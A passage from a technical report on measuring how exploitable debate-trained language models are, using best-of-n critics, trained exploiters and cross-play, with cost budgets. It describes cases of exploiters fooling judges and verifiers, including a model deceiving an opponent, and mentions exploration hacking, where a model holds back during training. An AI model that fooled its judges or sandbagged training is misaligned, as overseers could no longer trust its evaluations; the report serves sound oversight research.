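nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For n = 50 this is 2.93 nats, which means that the selected outputs are on average (in the geometric sense) at most about 19 times as likely as before. No single output can become more than 50 times as likely, since each of the 50 draws has only its original chance of producing it.

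| n | Chance of selecting the best of a pool of 50 | Largest shift, in nats | Chance that n new samples include a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.40 | 0.10% |
| 20 | 33% | 2.05 | 0.20% |
| 50 | 64% | 2.93 | 0.50% |

The last column shows the main weakness of best-of-n. Suppose Bob has a trick that would win nearly every game, but he uses it in only one critique in 10,000. A set of 50 samples has about a 0.5% chance of including it. The tester would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it on a given question. Wahi points out that a language model gives some probability to almost every text, so the practical limit is how many samples the tester has the compute to draw.

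Reinforcement learning also has to sample the trick before it can reinforce it. In a run of 51,200 debates, a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would appear about five times if training didn't make it more common. But when the trick wins, the weight update makes it more likely in later debates, and partial versions can earn reward before the full trick appears. Best-of-n doesn't update the weights, so it samples from the original probabilities on every question.

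### Why selection almost always finds a gain

Best-of-n improves on any player whose outputs vary in quality. Suppose Alice's expected share of the votes varies with Bob's critique, roughly following a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 10 critiques would hold her to about 35%, and the best of 50 to about 28%. If Bob used votes to pick the best of 50 critiques in every game, he would lower Alice's share by about 22 points, so NashConv is at least 0.22.

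At an exact equilibrium, Bob would never write a critique that did worse than another one open to him, so choosing the best of n critiques would gain nothing. A language model that samples its words at random is unlikely to reach that equilibrium. The best-of-n critic also gets n attempts and sees the judge's score for each, which Bob doesn't in an ordinary game. Any trained Bob who must write one critique without seeing its score first may therefore be unable to achieve some of the gain. As with Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, how to interpret the result depends on which opponents the tester wants to count.

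The gain is easier to interpret when compared across checkpoints. If selection helps less at the end of training than at the start, Bob may have learned to write his better critiques at the first attempt. However, the gain would also shrink if all his critiques had become alike, and Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning made models' outputs less varied. A tester should also sample critiques from the starting model or an early checkpoint, since they may include attacks the final Bob no longer tries.

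If the judge reasons before voting, the tester has to estimate each critique's score from a few sampled votes, and many of the best critiques will tie. With eight votes per critique, best-of-50 can't separate a critique that always wins from one that wins 95% of the time but happens to get all eight. The selected critique also needs new votes because, as discussed earlier, the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

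### A full tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Gould and colleagues used best-of-n to imitate debate training as a whole. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge read each finished debate, and the probability it gave to "yes, the solution is correct" was Alice's payoff. Gould and colleagues then worked backwards, applying best-of-n to the rebuttals, then the critiques, and finally the solutions. Because all the debates had already been sampled and judged, they could change n separately for each turn without playing new games.

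In their main experiments, Gould and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions were programming problems, formal proofs in the Lean language and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of its attempts, which left room for improvement.

Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the judge rewarded convincing mistakes. Adding a critic countered this on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

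Beyond that, selecting better critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. It seemed to help slightly in the programming debates with rebuttals. Gould and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, and couldn't tell whether this effect was real. They say the results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions of mixed difficulty.

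The effect of selection varied widely between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because the better critiques contained a working counterexample. On one of these, a weak critique contained none, and the judge gave the wrong solution a 59% chance of being correct. With a stronger critique, which included a small case where the program wrongly gives 6, that chance fell to zero. The stronger critique gave the right answer as 4 instead of 5, but it was correct that the program fails. On another problem, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and selection lowered accuracy.

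These results measure accuracy, but a convergence test needs payoffs. A critic could take many more votes from Alice without changing which of her solutions ranks highest. The exploit would then grow while her accuracy stayed the same. The same tree also contains the payoffs, so a tester could read the lower bound from it.

Gould and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Best-of-n treats each question separately, so it can't show a player learning one trick that works on every question. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes announced several flaws, withdrew them, and lost the judge's trust before reaching a real one. The main experiments also needed a judge that answers in one word, though a judge that reasoned first and voted eight times gave similar results in a check on the programming problems. The researchers did not test other debater prompts, and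 they consider the set of questions too small for broad conclusions.

### The cost of a tree and of a single layer

The full tree takes about 52,500 debater calls per question. About 95% of them are rebuttals, because the number of calls multiplies with every turn. Generating the tree with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at batch prices cost about $500 a question, and judging it cost about $3. At that rate, 28 questions would cost about $14,000.

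Even with a cheaper model, the tree would cost more than training. At Wells and colleagues' prices, a call with 1,750 input tokens and 768 output tokens costs about $0.00044. The tree would then cost about $23 a question, or $650 for all 28 questions, more than twice the $250 they spent on training. However, the tree lets the tester adjust each player separately without having to find a workable learning rate. It also works with commercial models whose weights the tester can't update.

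Testing a frozen Alice takes only one layer of the tree. The tester generates one solution for each of 500 questions and samples 50 critiques of each solution, or 25,000 critiques in total. These would cost about $11 before judging, and one vote on each from the small judge would add about $6. Giving Bob 768 tokens of private reasoning before each critique would double the $11. Generating the critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at Gould and colleagues' average price per call, would cost about $240, roughly half the price of the full tree for one question.

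The same test for Bob costs more. The tester samples 50 solutions for each question and looks for the ones that do best against him. Bob's critique of the same solution varies from sample to sample, so with only one critique of each, the tester would tend to pick solutions that happened to draw a poor one. Sampling four critiques of each solution brings the total to 125,000 calls, or about $55, and the tester still needs new critiques of the chosen solutions before trusting their scores.

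### Whether a critic has to be trained

Gould and colleagues concluded that a prompted critic was enough on most of their questions, but Kenton and colleagues found it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. In the latter's preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic run through an API did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

The two groups put very different amounts of pressure on Alice. Best-of-20 can shift her behaviour by about 2 nats, which gives her little opportunity to adapt to a fixed critic, but over a long training run she can learn which flaws the critic tends to miss and how to answer its usual complaints. *IB-RL* (2026) describes this effect in strategic dialogue, where an agent trained against a frozen counterpart learned to exploit that counterpart's habits and did much worse against others. Gould and colleagues suggest that optimising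 the critic may start to help only once Alice has learned to exploit the prompted one.

Training also lets Alice apply what she learns on one question to others, which best-of-n does not allow. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge's errors are more alike across questions than mathematical skills are. If so, after finding a trick that beats the judge and a fixed critic on one question, Alice would soon use it on all of them.

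Gould and colleagues' prompted critic also had help that a critic in training would not get. Even without selecting the most damaging critiques, Alice's score for each solution was an average over 50 critiques, while each attempt in Kenton and colleagues' training gets one critique. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Gould and colleagues' post found that averaging over more critiques and rebuttals had a large effect on the results, while choosing the most damaging ones had very little effect, except in the programming debates with rebuttals.

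The frozen critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments may simply have been poor ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises checking, before relying on a critic, that it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Kenton and colleagues report no such check for the frozen critics and give no accuracy figures or model names, so "essential" is a strong word for the evidence. Most likely, a good fixed critic helps at first and becomes less useful as Alice learns to beat it, which would reconcile the two studies' findings, but neither study tests this.

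A more useful experiment for convergence testing would run a stand-in critic and a trained exploiter against the same frozen Alice and compare their win rates. Gould and colleagues trained no critic, and Kenton and colleagues asked a different question, whether a frozen critic is good enough to train against. A frozen Alice can't adapt, so a fixed attack that would soon stop working in training might still beat her every time. This is a reason to expect stand-ins to work better as tests than as training partners.

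### What a win or a failed search supports

A stand-in's win in new games on new questions is as good as a win by a trained exploiter, because the lower bound on NashConv depends only on how well the opponent plays, not on how the tester found it. A prompted critic that cuts Alice's share from 50% to 40% shows that NashConv is at least 0.10. The tester then knows that training stopped short of equilibrium and can spend the exploiter budget on something else, unless the size of the gap matters. Further training would probably also find an exploit that turned up after $10 of searching.

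A report of a failed search should state which attacks the search could have found. If 6% of Bob's critiques use some winning attack, 50 samples will include it on about 95% of questions, and best-of-50 will almost certainly reveal it. If only one critique in 1,000 uses it, 50 samples will include it on about 5% of questions. If the attack lowers Alice's score by 30 points whenever it appears, her average would then fall by only 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. An exploiter that learned to use the attack every time would lower her average by 30 points.

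Rare attacks are easier to find by reading individual critiques than by looking at averages. Across 500 questions with 50 critiques each, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 critiques has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once. It would hardly change the average, but the critique that used it might stand out because it turned the judge against an otherwise convincing solution. The tester can read the critiques with the largest effects, describe what they have in common in a new prompt, and play a few hundred more games with that prompt. If Bob can then use the attack on demand, the tester has a strong stand-in opponent for a few dollars.

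Prompting and sampling will miss attacks that Bob can't carry out on request, such as finding counterexamples just beyond his ability, and attacks too rare to appear in the sample. A trained exploiter might learn either kind, so a failed search doesn't rule them out.

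## Opponents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can find attacks that prompting and sampling miss, but a training run can fail for reasons unrelated to the frozen player.

### Freezing one player

In self-play, each player's task changes whenever the other player learns something. If the tester freezes Alice, Bob's task stops changing, because Alice and the judge become a fixed part of his environment. Finding the best response to Alice is then an ordinary single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can work on it. The procedure is:

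1. Make two copies of the final model and freeze the one that plays Alice. If one model plays both roles and the tester trains it without copying it, every update to Bob changes Alice too.
2. Play games on the training questions with the original judge, word limits and rule for counting votes. Reward Bob with his share of the votes, and update him only on the text he wrote.
3. Save Bob at regular intervals, play each saved version on held-out questions, and keep the one that does best.
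4. Score that version again on a third set of questions, to remove the selection bias described earlier.
5. Swap the roles, freezing Bob and training a new Alice.

The new Alice's vote share against the frozen Bob, minus the frozen Alice's share against the new Bob, gives the lower bound on NashConv.

The opponent's reward has to be the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob against a frozen Alice using an answer key, which doesn't show the most votes Bob could have won by whatever means.

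If the new Bob does no better, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that Alice wasn't exploration hacking, which means holding back during training. This evidence is weaker when one model plays both roles, because a model that held back as Alice might also hold back as Bob. Training a second exploiter from a different model would strengthen the evidence.

### Small games with a known answer

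Timbers and colleagues tested the method on two bluffing games, Liar's Dice and a miniature form of poker called Leduc. Both are small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best response, so the researchers could measure how much of the true NashConv their exploiters found. The frozen players either moved at random or had trained by reinforcement learning for 100,000 games.

| Game | Frozen player | True NashConv | Found by exploiters | Share found |
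|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

These results are good, but the players were easy to exploit. Even the trained ones were slightly more exploitable than random players. The exploiters also searched ahead before each move and could consult the frozen player's policy during the search, which a debater normally can't do. An exploiter in a debate will probably find a smaller share, and the tester won't know how much smaller.

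Training an exploiter is a poor choice when the best response can be calculated exactly. In Leduc poker, training took 150 seconds, five million times longer than the 30 microseconds needed for the exact calculation. For large games such as chess and Go, where the exact calculation is impossible, Timbers and colleagues trained for one day, using 64 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to play games and four more to update the network.

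Trained exploiters didn't always beat methods that use less compute. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, a search with a hand-written rule for valuing positions found 99% of the weakness of a player that always calls, while the trained exploiter found only 69%. Against a random player, the search found 65% and the trained exploiter 99%. Each method gives a valid lower bound on a player's weakness, so a tester who has run both can use the higher bound.

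A generally strong opponent isn't a good substitute for an exploiter either. A Leduc player very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response could have taken from the trained player. Equilibrium play protects a player from losing but isn't tailored to an opponent's particular mistakes.

### A chess run that found nothing

Timbers and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, and then trained exploiters against them. In Go, the exploiter beat AlphaZero however much AlphaZero searched, although more search made the exploit slower to learn. The exploiter steered the game towards final positions that AlphaZero wrongly evaluated as wins, so AlphaZero passed and ended the game. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, but the computer rules counted those stones. The exploiter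 won under the rules of the game it was playing, as does a debater that exploits a biased judge.

In chess, the exploiter succeeded against a checkpoint from 50,000 training updates but failed against checkpoints from 100,000 updates or later. Timbers and colleagues attribute these failures to the exploiter starting from random weights and never winning, which left it no successful games to learn from.

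The later checkpoints were probably still exploitable. Without search, the chess agent's network couldn't beat the conventional chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting, and with search it couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5. Better opponents almost certainly existed, but the training run didn't find them. Further runs gave similar results, but repeating a run guards only against bad luck, and runs with the same poor starting point can all fail for the same reason.

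A debate exploiter is less likely to have this problem if it starts with a reasonable share of the votes. Suppose Bob starts with 1% of the votes, and training compares eight debates on each question. With one vote per debate, he loses all eight debates on 92% of the questions and learns nothing from them. With eight independent votes per debate, he gets no votes on about 53% of the questions. This is one case where more votes can be worth the extra compute. A new Alice would also learn nothing against a Bob who wins every vote whatever she writes, but her failure to improve would then be the correct result, because no Alice could do better.

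The tester should therefore look at the exploiter's learning curve before interpreting a failure. If the exploiter's reward stayed flat, the run provides little evidence about the frozen player. If the reward rose and then levelled off at a small gain, the search worked at least to some extent.

### Small exploiters against strong players

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player in general. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. They then trained a separate exploiter for each seat at the table against frozen checkpoints of Solly. Each exploiter was a tiny network, with three layers of 64 units, and was trained for a million steps.

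In the two-player game, the exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly. OpenAI's o3, a far larger reasoning model, won 45%, and GPT-4.1 won 40%. A tester who used only o3 and GPT-4.1 as opponents would have found no exploit.

In the three-player game, the exploiters earned about 1.0 unit per round against a very early Solly and about 0.25 against much later checkpoints. A player that won every round by bidding successfully would earn 2. Because every exploiter had the same training budget, the drop is good evidence that Solly became harder to exploit. A larger exploiter network did no better, which Dewey and colleagues take as a sign that network size wasn't the limit. They still call the exploiters' score a lower bound.

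*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test of several two-player training methods. For each method, it takes the player with the highest Elo rating and trains an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving. The exploiter won more than half its games against each of these players. Against the top-rated player from a method that trained each player independently, it won 96% of games from one side and 91% from the other. So the highest-rated player in a tournament can still be very easy to exploit.

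Easy exploits may disappear while the worst ones remain. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Their exploiters used search instead of a new training run. On each turn, the exploiter sampled possible moves, estimated how each would do against sampled moves from the other players, and chose the best.

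The strongest exploiters drew half their candidate moves from the frozen agent's policy and used the agent's estimates of who was winning. They won 48% of games against six copies of the agent, where an equally strong player would win 14%, and this hardly changed during training. A weaker exploiter had to rely on a policy that imitated humans, value estimates from a separate run, and only a few samples of its opponents' moves. Its success fell as training went on, so a tester with only this exploiter might have concluded that the agents were approaching equilibrium.

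### KataGo before and after retraining

The most thorough work on exploiters targets KataGo, a Go program that had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and played far better than any human. An exploiter with random weights would lose nearly every game against it, the same difficulty Timbers and colleagues had in their chess runs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore started the exploiter against an older, weaker KataGo checkpoint and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

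The first exploiter learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained a second exploiter, which learned to make KataGo leave a large ring of its stones open to capture. Both exploiters lose to human amateurs. Playing KataGo against other strong Go programs would probably never have revealed either weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The old exploiter never beat it, but training the exploiter further, with 8% of the compute spent on the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. They also ran nine rounds of their own, alternately training KataGo to resist the latest exploiter and training the exploiter to beat the new KataGo. The table shows the exploiter's compute as a share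 of the compute used to train the player it attacked.

| Frozen KataGo | Exploiter's compute | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no search | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Original, with superhuman search | under 14% | over 97% |
| Retrained by its developer, moderate search | 6% | 91% |
| After nine rounds, moderate search | under 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds, very heavy search | 26% | 42% |

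Players in rounds five, six and eight of the nine also looked more robust than they were, because the exploiters trained to beat them did relatively poorly. The final exploiter beat all of these players, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters had become stuck during training. A tester with exploiters for several checkpoints can run the same check by playing every exploiter against every checkpoint. With five of each and 400 games per pairing, this would cost about $26 at the prices Wells and colleagues paid, excluding the cost of judging.

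The small percentages in the table may not carry over to oversight games. KataGo's original training was so long that even a fraction of a percent of it came to 20 GPU-days. Wells and colleagues trained for only 100 steps, and an exploiter may need a large part of that many steps just to learn one new behaviour.

### Exploiters trained against language models

In an early example with language models, Kirchner and colleagues tested whether their verifier became harder to fool with each round of prover-verifier training. During training, one model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so the sneaky prover might have become slower to fool the verifier only because it shared weights with the helpful one. They therefore froze each verifier and trained new provers against it in only the sneaky role.

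Each attack used one of three rewards. One was the verifier's score alone, and the other two combined that score, in different ways, with a check that the solution was wrong. Running all three attacks on verifiers from five rounds took 15 runs for each verifier size, with a limit of 8,000 steps per run. The original provers trained for 4,000 steps a round, so the three attacks on a round could together take up to six times as many steps as the training they tested.

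For the first two rewards, an attack succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored those solutions as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third, it succeeded when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks generally took more steps against larger verifiers and those from later rounds. A verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover resisted every attack after the first round. Against a verifier one-thousandth the prover's size, two of the three attacks kept working until the last of the five rounds.

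The trend depended on how the verifier was trained. When Kirchner and colleagues used a different reward in the main training, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds one and three, and rose again only from round five. They suspect the helpful and sneaky provers adopted different styles, so the verifier learned to tell the styles apart instead of learning to find errors. They also say their attacks are far from a complete test.

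More recent work has trained exploiters against frozen language models in games without a judge. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a bargaining game in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to split a set of coins. A hidden rock-paper-scissors hand determines how much the coins are worth to each player. The exploiter was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with low-rank adapters. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which was frozen and set to low reasoning effort.

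Averaged over three seeds, the exploiter did badly at first, but after about 50 steps it began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap kept growing. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, available only through an API, showed a similar pattern. Training an exploiter requires the frozen player's replies but not its weights, so a tester can train one against a commercial model.

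Piche and colleagues then trained exploiters against a player that cooperates but punishes greed, and found no exploit in eight seeds. This failure is more informative than the one in chess because these exploiters did learn the best reply to such a player, which is to cooperate. It still doesn't prove that no exploit exists. Both players can also gain at once in this game, so the results don't translate directly into NashConv.

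In a game with very few moves, a tester can find a good response without any training. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests language models on versions of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. It uses half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's choice and the other half to measure how well that choice does. Without access to a source of random numbers, the models were clearly exploitable, and the opponent gained between 16% and 56% of its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model.

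With random numbers, Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared unexploitable, since the opponent's measured gain was −1.5%. However, the data were consistent with a gain of up to 14.3% for an opponent that knew exactly how often the model made each choice. This upper limit can be calculated only because the game has so few choices. A tester who finds no exploit in a debate can't calculate a comparable limit.

### Cheaper ways to train an exploiter

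Training a full-length exploiter for each role, with several seeds and checkpoints, takes up to 2fsk times the compute of the original run, as explained earlier. Most ways of reducing this compute weaken the exploiter, which biases the lower bound downwards.

**Starting from the latest opponent.** An exploiter that starts from the final Bob avoids the problem in the chess runs, because he already knows the format and can win votes. But it will tend to find variations on what he already does. Most of the KataGo exploiters that started from the ring attack found new versions of it. An exploiter that started from an early checkpoint of the original ring-attack exploiter found a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Another with the same early start found the ring attack again, so starting early helps exploration but doesn't guarantee a new attack. With two seeds,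 it makes sense to start one from the final Bob and the other from the model before debate training. When comparing how much compute they use, the tester should include any compute spent on producing the starting checkpoint.

Low-rank adapters reduce the compute needed for weight updates. They also save memory when one model plays both roles, because a server can keep one copy of the model's weights and apply the adapter only on the exploiter's turns. An adapter might not be able to represent an exploit that requires a large change in the model, but Piche and colleagues' exploiter shows that adapters are enough for at least some exploits.

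Piche and colleagues' exploiter was also much smaller than the model it beat. A small model may be able to learn a persuasive style or a false claim that works on the judge. It is less likely to find a subtle mathematical error, so its failure is only weak evidence that there are no exploits that require skill.

Using a smaller set of questions saves compute only if Alice's solutions are reused, as in cross-play. In the earlier example of a two-turn debate with long private reasoning, Alice writes just over half the tokens. If Bob makes all eight of his attempts at a question against the same solution, the players write about 47% fewer tokens. Using the same few solutions throughout training would raise the saving to at most 53%, but Bob might memorise facts about those solutions instead of learning a general attack. His score would then be too high on the training questions and too low on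 new ones. Training Alice against a frozen Bob doesn't allow the same saving, because Bob has to write a new critique of every new solution.

Giving Bob the same solution for all eight attempts may also help him learn, because differences in his reward then come from his own critiques and the judge rather than from variation in Alice's solutions. Similarly, when Piche and colleagues trained their cooperative players on the bargaining game, learning stalled unless they compared games with the same random deals.

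If the only question is whether an exploit exists, a tester can stop as soon as the exploiter reliably wins, though this will underestimate the size of the exploit. Stopping because the exploiter doesn't seem to be improving is riskier. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, a tester who gave up after 40 steps would have wrongly reported that GPT-OSS-120B was safe from this exploiter. It is better to choose the number of steps in advance and use all of them unless the exploiter wins sooner.

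**Extrapolating the learning curve.** The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning runs might predict an exploiter's final vote share, but only once that share has started to level off. Before that, curves with very different ceilings look the same. The table shows two invented exploiters that follow this formula, both starting with 50% of the votes and having a steepness of 2. The weak one has a ceiling of 55% and is halfway from 50% to that ceiling at step 100, while the strong one has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point at step 218.

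| Training step | Weak exploiter's vote share | Strong exploiter's vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.0% | 69.1% |

At step 100, the strong and weak exploiters are only one point apart, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 39,000 games per side. A tester who fitted the curve at this stage could easily mistake either exploiter for the other. Of the shortcuts discussed here, only extrapolation can overestimate the exploit as well as underestimate it.

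### Steps to exploit

An exploiter with a small budget can still help compare checkpoints. The tester decides in advance what counts as an exploit, such as lowering Alice's vote share by ten points on held-out questions, and sets a limit on training steps. The tester then trains a new exploiter against each checkpoint and records how many steps it takes to succeed. Kirchner and colleagues used this measure for their verifiers. Tseng and colleagues define a similar one, the compute needed to train an exploiter that wins.

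The comparison is fair only if every exploiter has the same starting model, settings, questions and step limit. Some runs will reach the limit without succeeding. If the limit is 200 steps, the tester should report these runs as "more than 200 steps", not as 200. With three seeds, the median can still be calculated if only one run fails. If the other two succeed after 40 and 70 steps, the median is 70 however long the third would have taken.

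In Wells and colleagues' set-up, testing Alice at five checkpoints, with three seeds and a limit of 50 steps, would cost at most about $1,900. The actual cost would usually be lower because successful runs stop early.

Checking the exploiter often during training raises the risk of a false alarm, as with any repeated test. The tester can avoid most false alarms by requiring a second success in new games before stopping.

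Steps to exploit can rise even when the players are no closer to equilibrium. If every exploiter starts from the same weak Bob, those trained against later checkpoints need more steps to catch up with a stronger Alice before they can beat her. To tell what kind of gain an exploiter has found, the tester can play it against other checkpoints of Alice. A Bob who beats all of them has probably become a better debater, which suggests that training stopped too soon, whereas one who beats only the frozen Alice has found a weakness specific to her. Both gains count towards NashConv, but more self-play is more likely to remove the first.

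The result can also depend on how much the frozen player searches. When KataGo used little search, Tseng and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat a version retrained over nine rounds sooner than the original exploiter had learned to beat the original KataGo. With more search, the retrained version was much harder to beat than the original, and the exploiter still won only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days. For language models, the length of private reasoning could have a similar effect, so the frozen player should have the same reasoning budget in the test as in use.

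## How a developer might divide a diagnostic budget

Six full-length exploiters would reveal more about a trained pair of players than any other test described so far, but they take more than four times the compute of the original run. A few thousand ordinary games might reveal a fault that the exploiters would also find. To choose between tests, a developer has to estimate how much compute each one takes, how likely it is to reveal an exploit if one exists, and what the developer would do differently after seeing the result.

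### When a test is worth its cost

A test is worth running when

chance of changing the decision × loss avoided > cost of the test.

A test can change the release decision only if an exploit exists, the test reveals it, and the developer acts on it. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, any money spent on the test is wasted.

The loss a diagnostic could prevent depends on what the developer plans to do after the run. After a small research run, the developer might plan to spend $3,000 on more experiments with the same game, and a flaw in the game would waste that money. If the model is going to do research with little supervision, the loss could be much larger and harder to express in dollars.

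Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the final players have an exploit serious enough to act on. The table shows three tests of the $250 debate run, each done only if the previous one finds nothing. The share of exploits each test finds is a guess, and for the later tests it is a share of the exploits that the earlier tests missed.

| Test | Cost | Chance that an exploit exists | Share of exploits found | Chance of finding one | Smallest loss that justifies the test |
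|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pair against saved opponents | $48 | 30% | 20% | 6% | $800 |
| One 60-step exploiter | $150 | 26% | 50% | 13% | $1,200 |
| Six full-length exploiters | $1,100 | 15% | 70% | 10% | $10,700 |

With $3,000 at stake, the developer should run the first two tests and skip the third. When the $48 test finds nothing, the chance that an exploit exists falls only from 30% to 26%, so the developer still has good reason to train an exploiter. If all three tests find nothing, the chance that an exploit exists is 5%.

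The low-cost tests usually come first because finding an exploit ends the search. Suppose tests X and Y cost c_X and c_Y, and each would find an exploit with probability p_X or p_Y if the developer ran it first. Starting with X costs c_X + (1 − p_X)c_Y on average, since the developer runs Y only if X finds nothing. Starting with Y costs c_Y + (1 − p_Y)c_X. Starting with X is therefore better when

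p_X / c_X > p_Y / c_Y.

By this rule, the $48 test should come before the $150 exploiter if it is at least a third as likely to find something. It should come before the six full-length exploiters if it is at least 5% as likely.

The probabilities should include only results that would change the developer's decision. Best-of-50 takes less compute than cross-play, but it almost always finds some gain, so finding one rarely changes the decision. If an old Alice beats the final Bob, he has probably forgotten something, and the developer can put old opponents back into training. The budgets below therefore put cross-play before best-of-50.

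OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in a similar order. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity run on every token it writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of compute.

### Three budgets for the $250 run

The table shows how a developer might spend 20%, 100% or 600% of the cost of the run. The amounts leave out the judge.

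| | 20% ($50) | 100% ($250) | 600% ($1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pair against saved opponents, with rescoring | $48 | $48 | $48 |
| Best-of-50 | none | $14 | $14 |
| Trained exploiters | none | up to $150 | about $1,100 |
| Rescoring exploiters and repeating failed runs | none | $38 | about $340 |

With one vote per game from the weaker judge, the original run would cost about $272 and the first test about $56, so the test would still cost about 20% as much as the run. Best-of-50 is the exception because the judge has to vote on all 25,000 samples, which raises its cost from $14 to about $25.

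With $50, the developer plays the final Alice and Bob against all 20 saved opponents in the other role, with 400 games per pairing. The strongest old Alice and the strongest old Bob then play 1,600 new games each against the final players. With these new games, the developer can reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points between the two win rates. These tests can reveal forgetting, large cycles and training that stopped while the players were still improving. They will miss a winning style of argument that neither player had learned at any saved checkpoint.

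With $250, the developer can add attacks on the final players. In this six-text debate, the best turn for best-of-50 is Bob's final response, because the judge votes right after it. The $14 pays for 50 samples of that response on each of 500 questions. If the developer applied best-of-50 to Bob's first critique instead, each sample would need a rebuttal and a final response before the judge could score it.

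A developer with the budget for only one exploiter has to choose which role to train. If Alice gets 30% of the votes in self-play, a new Bob can gain at most 30 percentage points, while a new Alice can gain up to 70. This favours training a new Alice, unless Bob wins so reliably that she gets no reward to learn from. If the votes are close to even and people will use Alice's solutions, a new Bob is the better choice because he may learn to expose flaws that the old Bob missed.

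Sixty steps leaves little margin, because the exploiter that Piche and colleagues trained for their bargaining game began to gain only after about 50 steps, and a slower one would still look like a failure at step 60. A run with a single seed could also fail by chance. A run that updates only one player should cost closer to $110, but the developer should set aside the full $150 because the learning rate may need changing after the first attempt.

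The other $38 first pays for choosing and rescoring the exploiter. Testing a version from every tenth training step in 400 games costs about $6. Playing 1,600 new games with the chosen exploiter and 1,600 with the player it replaces costs another $8. The remaining $24 can pay for judge votes or a few more training steps.

With $1,500, the developer trains three full-length exploiters for each role. The $340 left over is enough to repeat one or two failed runs. Using three seeds per role protects against an unlucky run, but all six exploiters may miss the same attack if they start from similar models or can't reason for long enough to find it. The results also can't show whether an exploiter wins because the player is weak or because the judge is easily fooled.

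If the $48 test finds an exploit, it makes more sense for the developer to change the training and test again than to spend the whole $1,500 on testing one pair. Retraining for $250 and running the $250 set of tests costs $500, so $1,500 would pay for three rounds.

### Larger runs

Using a more compute-intensive model increases the compute for the run and the tests by a similar factor, so their shares of the budget stay about the same. Training for longer changes those shares, because the number of cross-play games needed depends on the size of the gap the developer wants to detect, not on the length of the run.

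If the debate run had 1,000 steps instead of 100, it would cost about $2,500, and the $48 test would be 2% of the training cost instead of 19%. A 20% budget would be $500, enough to cover everything in the $250 plan and train the exploiter for 160 steps instead of 60. Six full-length exploiters would cost about $11,000, still more than four times as much as the training.

It is unclear whether 160 steps would be enough against players trained for 1,000. The KataGo exploiters were trained with between 0.13% and 26% of the compute used to train their opponent.

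Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. At that scale, a 20% diagnostic budget would be 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $130,000 to $190,000. This is a lot for a diagnostic, but full-length exploiters would cost millions.

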